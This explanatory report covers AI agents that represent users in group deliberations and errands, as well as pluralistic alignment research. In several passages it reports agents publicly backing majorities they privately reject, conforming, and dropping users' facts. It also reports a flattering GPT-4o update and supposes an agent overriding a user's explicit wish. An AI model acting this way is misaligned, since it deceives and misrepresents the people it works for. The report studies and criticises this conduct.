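Users can edit everything their agents have written, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email points each user to an action that might misrepresent her. Yet of the 91 people whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked at what their agents submitted. A correction usually also updates the agent's memory, which improves what it writes later but doesn't change its earlier opinions in other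 deliberations. The user has to find and fix those herself, which takes more work the more her agent has done. When a user edits an opinion, the site can't tell whether she is correcting the agent or has changed her mind.

### Whose agent gets its way

In the largest test with people so far, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind recruited 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities (*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). Each participant tried three processes in random order, each with a randomly chosen topic. In one, the participant joined the discussion directly. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then took part for them. In the third, a single model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone. The rest of the group always consisted of AI personas, so even in the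 direct discussion, one person was talking with four agents.

On average, participants rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10, with representation by an agent at 6.9 and with the single model at 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% matches the result of a satisfaction questionnaire. The standardised effects give 58% for the ratings out of 10 and 40% for ratings collected during the discussions. The fairness result is firmer because representation by an agent and direct discussion didn't differ significantly on fairness.

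Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, and adjusting for that judgment barely reduced their measured preference for speaking themselves. They seem to have valued taking part for its own sake. Some complained of having no agency, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". Participants also learned less when an agent spoke for them. Their own preferred budgets moved by an average of 13.9 percentage points, compared with 15.4 when they spoke themselves. One purpose of deliberation is to change people's minds through argument, and people who send an agent miss part of that.

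**Influence.** In a separate experiment, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions in which simulated people gave their agents randomly chosen instructions. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched the one a person had wanted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

If someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 across four priorities and the group chose 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

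Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences as numbers. Exaggerating the numbers worked less well than stating them plainly. Agents that spoke later also did better, as did those running on Claude Opus 5. Those running on Mistral Large did worse than the rest. Whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no significant difference. With so many discussions, even a small effect would be statistically significant, so these results show the direction of each advantage more clearly than its importance.

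An agent that copies its user's manner could therefore reduce her influence if she is brief and accommodating. Anthis and colleagues tested instructions to agents, not cultures, and they name non-Western participants as a gap for future work, so it is only an inference that such agents would disadvantage people from cultures with more reserved styles. The inference also depends on agents reflecting their users' manner. If every agent argued equally hard whatever its user's style, a quiet person might have more influence than she would in a meeting. Each agent already had one message per round, which evened out the number of turns but not their length. Limits on total words could address length, and Anthis and colleagues suggest something similar but haven't tested it.

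### How agents in a discussion come to agree

Anthis and colleagues first gave agents a more open-ended task, writing a policy on governing swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Such easy agreement is a problem for anyone whose agent is supposed to disagree on their behalf. The researchers switched to budgets because a fixed sum forces a choice between priorities.

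Two forces can explain much of this agreement. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told agents one at a time what all the others thought and asked which of two opinions they supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of supporting opinion A nearly always fitted the same curve:

P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

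Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, β is the strength of the pull toward the majority, and h is the model's own lean toward A. The tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The table shows what the curve implies for a group that starts with 70% supporting A (m = 0.4), using β = 2 purely as an illustration.

| The model's own lean | Chance that the next agent supports A | Share supporting A in the long run |
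|---|---|---|
| None (h = 0) | 83% | 98% |
| Slightly toward B (h = −0.1) | 77% | 97% |
| Strongly toward B (h = −0.5) | 40% | Under 1% |

Conformity amplifies the group's initial majority unless the model has a strong bias toward the opposing view, in which case most agents adopt the view the model favors. In both cases, almost no agents end up holding the other view. The agents in this experiment had no memory and represented nobody, so the curve does not show how agents behave when they act for a user.

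Giving agents someone to represent helps with some models. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026), groups of ten agents discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. Five agents had personas strongly in favour and five had personas strongly against. After each round, the agents answered six survey questions, which placed them on a scale from −1 to 1. In a control condition, they answered the same questions without discussion. The table gives the final spread of opinion as a standard deviation.

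| Model | Spread without discussion | Spread after discussion | Agents still on their assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

Without discussion, every agent stayed on its side, so the discussion caused the changes of side. Whether an agent held its position depended heavily on the model. A user whose agent ran on GPT-4.1 would still have had an advocate after 20 rounds, while one whose agent ran on Claude Opus 5 might not. The oldest model in the table held its position best, so there is no reason to assume that newer models are better advocates. The groups were small, with only three to five runs for each. Every agent in a group used the same model, and each persona was one sentence long.

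Agents with milder personas sometimes drifted even without discussion. The spread among Claude Opus 5 agents with these personas fell from 0.47 to 0.14 when they did not discuss the question, and it ended at about the same level when they did. Convergence alone is therefore poor evidence of conformity. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, found the same with exam questions on which GPT-4o agents had disagreed. The agents changed 37% of their answers when asked to reconsider without seeing anyone else's. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29% to another agent's answer after seeing what the others had chosen. Slightly more of those switches corrected a mistake than introduced one. That is a reason to welcome some conformity on exam questions, but it does not apply when an agent is supposed to report what its user wants, because there is no shared correct answer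 for the group to find.

The model that a group of agents runs on often predicts the group's final position. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents opposing positions and different facts about moral dilemmas and news stories, then let them discuss for three rounds. The group's final majority matched the answer the model gave when asked directly in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on which agents could talk to each other. Chance would give about half if yes and no were equally common. The agents also stopped mentioning many of the most important facts. When discussing news stories, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of these facts, compared with 19% over three rounds without interaction. An agent acting for someone can therefore end up voting against her position and leaving out her reason for it. If she opposes a bus route because it would bypass the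 only clinic in her district, the final text may just say that some residents had concerns.

Part of the loss happens because agents keep objections to themselves. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked agents for a private answer as well as a public one, and found that many publicly backed a majority they privately disagreed with. Their mathematical model gives a threshold for how often agents can do this before a correct minority loses its chance to persuade a wrong majority:

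c* = γ / (γ + a)

In this formula, γ is the net rate at which open disagreement corrects people's answers, and a is the rate at which agents come to believe the majority view they have stated. If γ is 0.3 and a is 0.2, the minority can win only if agents hide their dissent less than 60% of the time. Agents hid their dissent less often when told to answer honestly and more often when told to value cohesion. A developer who instructs agents to be constructive team members may therefore be silencing some of the users those agents represent, though the tasks tested had correct answers and didn't involve users' preferences.

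Agents can conform to a group before its discussion starts. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, an older experiment with GPT-3.5, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave agents different nationalities and had them debate international relations. The agent that opened a debate often changed its position after learning only the other agents' nationalities. Agents told to stand firm and debate were less consistent overall than agents told to collaborate. Including one agent from each country therefore doesn't ensure that the group hears each country's view.

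Wan and colleagues found that agents told to be stubborn stayed much more divided, although they lost facts at about the same rate. But a stubborn agent may refuse a good compromise, such as accepting the bus route in return for a stop at the clinic. To bargain well for its user, an agent needs to know which positions she would trade and for what, but the interviews and memory files in these studies mostly recorded only the positions themselves.

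## When an agent should and should not follow the majority

Researchers can measure how far an agent amplifies the majority's choice, but whether the amplification is wrong is a moral question, and the answer can differ between a choice of train seat and a vote. The debate has three main arguments: one for making the most common choice, one against amplifying it, and one for following the customs of the user's own culture.

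### The case for the common default

The argument has four steps:

1. The user has left something open, and the agent can't finish the errand without settling it.
2. The agent doesn't know what this particular user wants.
3. The most common choice among people like her suits more of them than any other, so it is wrong least often.
4. The agent should be wrong as seldom as possible, so it should make that choice.

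The first step often fails, because the agent could ask the user. But an agent that asked about everything would be useless, so some gaps in what it knows will always remain. The arithmetic in the third step is hard to improve on for those gaps. The argument's weak points are the phrase "people like her" and the assumption that all errors count the same.

The argument for following the majority doesn't specify which group's majority to follow, and wedding guests in Jakarta may favour different gifts from a company's customers worldwide. A good answer is to use whichever group best predicts the user's choice, which can be tested. But better prediction may mean sorting people by religion, ethnicity or class, and a user may object to this even when the agent guesses correctly.

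Differences in stakes are easier to deal with. Suppose an agent orders lunch for a visitor, and 95% of visitors would slightly prefer the dish with nuts while the other 5% are allergic. If a visitor in the first group loses 1 unit when the nuts are left out, and an allergic visitor loses 100 when they are included, then including nuts has an expected loss of 5 and leaving them out has an expected loss of 0.95. Leaving them out is better whenever the allergic visitor's loss is more than 19 times the other's. The argument still holds if "wrong least often" is changed to "least harmful on average", but the agent then needs to know how bad each error would be for people unlike its typical user.

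The objection about who bears the errors is more serious. Suppose an agent has ten defaults, such as the day it keeps free of meetings and the food it orders, and each default suits 80% of users. The average user gets two wrong defaults, while someone in the minority on every point gets ten. The number of people in that position depends on whether the minorities overlap.

| Who is in the minority | Average errors | Users with no errors | Users with five or more | Users with ten |
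|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people on each point, at random | 2 | 11% | 3% | 1 in 9.8 million |
| The same people on every point | 2 | 80% | 20% | 20% |

Real populations fall between the two rows, but religion, language and income each affect many choices, so some people will be in the minority repeatedly. Both rows average 2, so a company that tracks only its average error rate can't tell them apart.

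Spreading the errors more evenly is a poor solution. If the company switched five of the ten defaults to the minority's choice, the average would rise from 2 errors to 5, because everyone in the second row would meet five. Asking works much better when preferences come bundled like this. If one question is as annoying as one wrong default, asking it would cut the average burden from 2 to 1. But the 80% of users who had no errors would be slightly worse off, so a company that tested both versions and kept the one most users preferred would drop the question.

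### The case against amplification

The second argument is that when many agents each fill gaps with the common choice, rare options become rarer. Variety benefits people other than the person choosing, but nobody running an errand has much reason to consider that benefit. Society can therefore end up worse off even if every user is content with what her agent did.

For example, suppose a town has 1,000 weddings a year. In 120 of them, the couple would hire traditional musicians, who need 100 bookings a year to stay in business. Agents book a DJ unless told otherwise, and half of those couples accept the DJ because correcting the agent takes effort. Bookings fall to 60 and the musicians go out of business. The couples who accepted a DJ didn't mind much, but now the other 60 couples, and everyone who marries later, can't hire the musicians either.

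Differing opinions also help a group find its mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) draws on philosophers of science who hold that the blind spots in a view often show only when someone compares it with another. One of the paper's examples is primatology, where explanations of animal hierarchies focused on males until more women entered the field. If agents write people's reports and opinions, and rare views disappear, the majority loses a check on its errors.

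Popular options may be popular because they are better, and the loss of variety does no harm when patients stop buying a useless remedy. Popularity is good evidence of quality when people choose independently, but much weaker evidence when agents choose things because they are popular. If a kettle has 10,000 sales and agents made 9,000 of them by picking the bestseller, only 1,000 reflect anyone's judgment of the kettle. On matters of taste, such as music at a wedding, there may be no objectively better option.

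People also conform without AI, for example by reading what is on bestseller lists or copying their neighbours' weddings, so it would be unfair to compare agents with a world in which everyone chooses independently. Amplification is measured against the choices people make themselves, which already include this conformity. There is also a moral difference, because people who copy their neighbours have usually noticed what the neighbours do and can decide not to follow them, while a user whose agent does the copying may not know there was a decision to make.

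Agents can also widen people's choices. Some agents with a personal profile picked less popular films and books than their users did, and an agent can attend a public consultation when its user has no time to. The argument is therefore against particular defaults rather than agents in general.

Wider participation also requires a real person behind each agent. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed sixteen papers and products that used language models in place of human research participants. Half of these cited more diverse data as a reason for doing so. Agnew and colleagues object that a simulated participant has no interests to represent and gains no say in the result. A model told to speak "as a farmer" does not bring any farmer into a meeting, while an agent briefed by a farmer at least conveys her instructions.

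Even where the argument against amplification succeeds, it doesn't follow that a single agent should pick something unusual. If a guest wants to give cash, her agent shouldn't send a carved box for the sake of cultural variety. The companies that set defaults for millions of people are mainly responsible for limiting amplification, and they can keep rare options visible without forcing them on anyone.

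### Epistemic injustice

Losing variety can also wrong the people whose views disappear. The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people in connection with knowledge and understanding, and distinguished two types. In testimonial injustice, listeners believe someone less than they should because they are prejudiced against people like her. In hermeneutical injustice, someone struggles to explain her experience because her society lacks the concepts to make sense of it.

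*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) illustrates the first type with Flint, Michigan, which switched its water supply to a polluted river. Residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage, but officials dismissed them until academic researchers found alarming levels of lead. Dismissing the complaints harmed the residents first, and it also deprived everyone else of a correct warning.

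Kay and colleagues extend Fricker's account to AI with four categories. "Generative amplified testimonial injustice" occurs "when generative AI magnifies and produces socially biased viewpoints from its training data". Models reproduce views that are common online more readily than those of marginalised people, and users may trust the fluent output over the people it misrepresents. If the output shapes what others write and believe, the dominant account spreads further. The other three categories are deliberate use of AI to discredit people, AI's failure to interpret experiences it has no framework for, and unequal access to knowledge through AI, for example because a model works worse in someone's language.

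The evidence for the amplified kind is weaker than the theory. Kay and colleagues cite tests from early 2023 in which GPT-3.5 wrote false narratives for 80 of 100 prompts and GPT-4 for all 100. One narrative described the parents of school-shooting victims as actors. But the testers had asked for falsehoods, so the results show that these old models complied with bad requests, not that they produced prejudice unprompted.

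The concept is also narrower than majority amplification, because Fricker's definition requires prejudice, and a model that favours common views may only be reflecting how often they appear in its data. A user who likes an unpopular brand of kettle suffers no injustice when her agent buys the bestseller. Amplification and injustice overlap when a view is rare in the data because people ignored or excluded those who held it. If a housing association's agent condenses 200 repair requests and leaves out the damp that only the tenants in the cheapest flats reported, those tenants go unheard as they would with a prejudiced clerk, even though the agent's method may be neutral.

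An agent asked to cut a Javanese household's spending might file a wedding contribution that the family owes in return under "gifts" and suggest skipping it. The family would then have to explain an obligation that the budgeting software has no category for.

### Whose values preference training encodes

In a paper subtitled "Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?", González Barman and colleagues examine whose views shape a model through human feedback. They discuss InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate answers. In a voluntary survey of the raters, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About 89% had a university degree, and none was 65 or older. The paper at one point describes the raters as almost half American, which doesn't match the survey it reprints.

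Most of the raters in the survey were not Westerners, so raters' backgrounds may not fully explain why models lean Western. The raters followed OpenAI's instructions, which gave examples of harmful answers and a list of protected groups that included veterans, as American anti-discrimination law does. OpenAI also chose raters partly for their agreement on rankings and on what counted as sensitive speech, which would tend to screen out people who saw things differently. A more varied group of raters may therefore change little if one company still writes the rules and selects for agreement.

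For this reason, González Barman and colleagues want a panel with varied backgrounds to decide on the instructions. They also warn against averaging disagreements into a "pseudo consensus" that treats minority views as noise. But they would exclude racist and sexist values, and they propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a limit because many countries already accept it, at least in law. They acknowledge that its interpretation is controversial. Their position has to be openly moral as well as procedural, because a panel that represented every existing value would include people who believe others don't deserve a seat on it.

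### The case for following the user's own culture

If the majority in the training data is foreign to a user, the agent should follow the majority in her own culture instead. Her culture's customs are more likely to match what she wants. The people who receive her messages and gifts will also judge them by local standards, whatever she thinks of those standards.

The point about recipients is stronger because it holds even for users who don't share the custom. The point about her own wishes is open to the objection that a national average isn't a personal preference. If half a country rates obedience to parents at 1 out of 5 and the other half at 5, the average is 3, and an agent that acts on it represents nobody. When there is a clear majority, an agent that follows it misrepresents everyone who disagrees, and for some of them that disagreement is an important part of who they are.

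A defender can reply that culture is only a starting guess, which the agent should drop once it knows more. That answers the objection if the agent does drop it. Suppose the guest in Jakarta writes, "Send them a book, not money. I know it isn't done." Local custom and the most common choice both favour cash, but she knows the custom and has rejected it, so the agent should send the book. She may face an awkward moment with her colleague, but that risk is hers to take. A warning would be reasonable if she seemed not to know the custom. An agent that sent cash anyway would be acting as her trustee, replacing her judgment with its own, without her permission.

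The case is harder when the user has not said what she prefers. A record that she once gave goods is evidence, but it may reflect one friendship rather than a principle, so the agent should ask. Some people who disagree with the majority also have good reason to keep quiet. Someone who has privately left her family's religion may not want a record of it, and a cautious agent would let her decline a religious gift without recording why.

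Other cases affect people besides the user. Suppose a landlord tells his agent to turn away applicants from a certain ethnic group, and most landlords in the city do the same. His instruction matches both the local custom and the most common choice, but none of these justifies the refusal, because the applicants bear the harm and had no say in the decision. Anyone who defends the refusal by appealing to the landlord's culture also overlooks that the applicants live in the same city and may understand its culture quite differently.

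Human rights set a usable limit on following the majority, since the Universal Declaration rules out racial discrimination. They give less guidance when a family wants men and women seated apart at a wedding. Some guests will see that as ordinary piety and others as an insult. An agent that books the tables takes part in the arrangement, but it can at least tell the user that some guests may object and leave the decision to the people it affects.

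### What developers tell agents to do

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models should "exercise good judgment" where instructions don't address a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that new defaults cover following relevant social norms and supporting people's ability to choose for themselves. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that users and developers can change most of the rules, and that firm limits apply only where people need protection.

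On this approach, local custom can guide the agent until the user says otherwise, so the guest in Jakarta would get her book. The Spec also limits how far a model may guess. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model substitutes its own judgment for the user's when it "privately decides" what she really wants. The model may point out something she could regret, such as an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction that she will change her mind as a decision she has made.

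The rules on memory in OpenAI's Model Spec are more specific. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, summarises them. A single request doesn't establish a lasting preference, and the model should keep what a user said separate from what it inferred. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the payee's bank details have changed.

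One of these rules could work against minorities. Under it, preferences that the agent infers never override explicit instructions from the user or from anyone with higher authority, such as the company that built the app. This protects dissenters who state their preferences. But suppose a shop instructs its agent to suggest boxed presents, and the agent has only inferred that a customer's family gives cash. The agent will then suggest boxed presents unless the customer tells it otherwise.

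Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as emphasising character and virtue. The difference matters most in situations that nobody foresaw. Outsiders can check whether an agent asked about changed bank details, but no rule will mention which register to use when replying to a Javanese wedding invitation, so good character may be the better guide there. Ideas of good character vary between cultures, though, and Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, favoured "Nordic" advice more than any other model in one comparison. OpenAI's approach has the same problem, because its models still have to judge which social norms are relevant.

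Both documents describe a developer's goals. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively flattering, which the Spec prohibited. An agent that complied fully could still get all ten defaults wrong for the same user, by considering each one separately and correctly judging that none was important enough to ask about.

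## Diverse data and training for many viewpoints

If an agent's defaults suit some cultures better than others, the obvious remedy is to train its model on more diverse data. Data can be diverse in several ways, and some are more useful than others to an agent that acts for one person.

### Three meanings of "diverse"

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever viewpoint it is given, such as that of a culture or a school of thought. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

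An agent acting for one person mainly needs to be steerable. When it sends a wedding gift for a guest, it can send only one, and that should be the gift the guest would choose. Showing the range of reasonable answers helps before the agent acts, when it offers the user a shortlist. Matching the population's distribution of choices is the least useful aim for a single errand, because picking options in proportion to their popularity satisfies fewer users than always picking the most popular one. If every agent follows its own user's preferences, though, their combined choices will match the population's distribution. That distribution is still useful as a first guess about a new user and as a check on all of a company's agents together.

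Each aim has its own difficulty. Presenting the range of reasonable answers requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and including too many gives fringe claims the same standing as well-supported ones. Steering a model by a label as broad as "Indonesian" risks stereotyping. A model that matches a population's opinions will repeat the harmful ones as often as people hold them, and a worldwide product has no obvious population to match.

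### Text and examples from more cultures

Sorensen and colleagues expect that pretraining a model on more text from a population would help it represent that population better. But *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) points out that most minority languages and cultures have far less text than the English-language web. Someone would have to produce more, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that this can exploit the people who label data in these languages, while companies promise that the resulting models will preserve their culture.

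Translating existing training data is cheaper than writing new examples in each language, but the translations keep the assumptions of the original. For example, a set of answers about weddings translated from English into Javanese could teach a model to explain gift registries without teaching it Javanese wedding customs. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with safety tests. Translating a generic English question about fraud would not produce one about *jeonse*, the Korean system of large lump-sum housing deposits.

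Another approach is to generate training examples from surveys. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned answers from the Integrated Values Survey into about 500,000 synthetic preference examples representing people in 25 countries. Training on them brought models closer to the target countries' cultural profiles, cutting the average error by up to 27.7%, though most of the error remained. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the adapted answers more representative of their national values.

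That is an improvement, but an evaluator in Mumbai might recognise an answer as typically Indian and still not want it from her own agent. Agarwal and colleagues found that the dataset preserves disagreement within countries, but a model can lose that disagreement in training. A model that knows about a culture may also fail to use that knowledge during a task. In the CASA tests, fine-tuning on cultural questions alone didn't make a shopping agent detect more unsuitable gifts.

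Country averages can hide where a model represents people's views poorly. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of public opinion in Asia, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6% for how well it represented people's answers to non-religious questions, but about 89.9% for religious ones. GPT-4o mini's score dropped by nearly the same amount. Prompts in the local language reduced the mismatch on religion, though an agent can't tell a user's faith from her language alone.

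### Raters from five countries

Developers can also recruit raters from more countries, but raters can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model that writes the candidate replies never produces a religious one, raters can't show that they prefer it.

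To see how narrow the range of candidate answers is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, compared people's preferences with models' answers. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as a request for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers to each in their own language. One was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B. For the other three, the researchers selected a balanced answer and one from each end of a scale of values.

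The analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced answers, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

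The models varied less than people did. When 21 of them answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner. 41% of people had scores in the area the models covered or further in the same direction. The other 59% preferred answers that were, on at least one scale, more traditional or more concerned with security than any model's average. The main analysis leaves out every case where someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, so it may understate how many people were happy with what models already write. The models leaned less this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

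Sampling more answers from the same model doesn't fix this. Only 15% of sets of four independent answers included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival answer. A higher temperature didn't reliably help, because more random wording doesn't necessarily express different values. Zhang and colleagues instead used "negatively correlated" sampling, in which each answer makes others of its kind less likely in the same set. They did this by asking a model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". With this method, 60% of sets included a traditional answer and 53% included a survival answer.

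They then tested whether models learn more from varied candidate answers. They took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of human preferences, and compared three sources of answers: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and varied sets from one Llama model. A judge model picked the answer that best fitted a chosen value, such as tradition. The researchers used these picks to adapt two Llama models, either by training them or by putting examples in the prompt.

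Models trained on varied sets of candidates expressed the chosen value better than their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time, while models trained on independent samples did so only about as often as chance. Asking one model for varied candidates therefore worked better than sampling 21 models independently. The experiment shows that varied candidates make a model easier to steer toward a broad value, but not that real users would be better served, because the same judge labelled the training data and scored the results.

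Zhang and colleagues also released Community Alignment, a dataset they used the new sampling method to collect from people, but the gains don't come from this dataset either. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where raters disagree, which is impossible with one rater per prompt. The median rater made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which makes the dataset more useful for personalisation. It has no data from Indonesia.

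Even representative data don't prevent amplification if the developer pools them into one reward, because preference training can turn an accurately represented 70% majority into one of 84% or more. Castro and colleagues' theory suggests giving rare preferences extra weight. Developers can also avoid pooling preferences into a single reward.

### Separate preferences instead of one pooled reward

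Sorensen and colleagues describe a "jury" approach that estimates a separate reward function for each rater, or juror, and then combines the jurors' rewards with an explicit formula. One family of formulas is

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the values of an answer to each of the n jurors, and α sets how much weight goes to the jurors who do badly. At α = 0, W is the ordinary average. At α = 1 the expression is undefined, so the geometric mean is used instead. As α grows, W approaches the answer's value to the worst-off juror.

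Suppose answer A is worth 10 to 70% of jurors and 1 to the rest, while a compromise is worth 6 to everyone.

| α | Score of answer A | Score of the compromise | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3 | 6 | A |
| 1 | 5.0 | 6 | Compromise |
| 2 | 2.7 | 6 | Compromise |
| Very large | Close to 1 | 6 | Compromise |

Separate reward functions therefore don't protect a minority by themselves. With α = 0, the majority's favourite still wins, although the developer now has to choose that formula openly. An agent acting for one person can skip the combining step and use only her reward function, but a group that has to agree on a single text can't skip it.

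The main obstacle is that estimating each person's function precisely may take a lot of data, as Sorensen and colleagues warn. Few users will complete 67 comparisons before asking an agent to book a train. Grouping people by nationality or another trait reduces the data needed but reintroduces stereotyping. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists techniques for adapting a model to a person or group using very little information. One of these, Group Preference Optimization, adds a module to the model that predicts a group's answers from a few examples. This could give an agent a better starting guess about a new user.

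### Rules written by the public

A developer can write values down instead of inferring them from ratings. In constitutional AI, a model judges and revises answers according to a list of principles, and those judgments guide its training. The list is easier to inspect than thousands of ratings, but someone has to write it. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to write it. They believe theirs was the first project to fine-tune a language model on principles gathered this way.

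The team, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used the Polis platform to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive entries.

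Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that agreed. The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The chosen principles do govern people who voted against them, but the score works more like a mutual veto. If 95% of a large group and 50% of a group half its size support a statement, 80% of people agree, but the score is only 0.475, so the statement fails. The score would be the same if the two groups' levels of support were swapped. The method stops the majority from imposing a divisive rule, but it also stops a minority from getting a rule that matters mainly to its members.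 *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests treating the choice of principles as an election with several winners. Some such voting methods reserve a share of the winners for sizeable minorities.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, the lists of principles used in training. One constitution came from the public and the other from Anthropic. They shared about half their ideas, but the public's placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. On BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, such as disability. Agents given vague errands may also rely on stereotypes, though BBQ doesn't test this.

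The public's model was also slightly worse at reflecting the public's opinions. Its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the principles on impartiality. People may want a chatbot to be neutral, but an agent that votes for someone has to represent her views. The study did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution.

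OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) applied a similar idea in 19 countries. About 1,000 people, a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible answers to each of several contentious prompts. A model applying OpenAI's Model Spec ranked the same answers and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting changes to the Spec, but did not check the final proposals with participants. Participants also had to read English, which excluded many of the people whom English-language defaults serve worst.

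In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released two versions of a set of criteria for good answers, which the same participants had written and rated. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, while the core version keeps up to four compatible ones per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list included a request for relevant Islamic context and another to avoid religious commentary unless asked. The core list had neither, but kept a request to mention gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants. In a follow-up test, the core version's scores matched 76% of the crowd's combined rankings of pairs of answers but only a little over 60% of individual choices, so an accurate summary of what a crowd wants can still be a poor guide to what one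 user wants.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping disagreement in the rules. Using Denmark as an example, it suggests marking each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would carry a minority version with the same standing as the main one, and a developer could offer it as an alternative setting. That would suit agents well, because a user could select the minority version instead of explaining her objection for every task. But a minority version would qualify only if a recognisable constituency supported it, so someone who dissents from her own community might have no version to choose. So far, Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in simulation, and they measured its resistance to bad-faith participants, not how well it serves minorities.

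### Models built for one country

A government or local company can also build its own model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, argues that the case for doing so is strongest where commercial models handle the national language or dialects badly. It adds that general models may apply the laws of a dominant country and give advice that is unlawful elsewhere. For legal questions, though, it suggests that a good commercial model with a controlled set of local documents may be safer than a national model.

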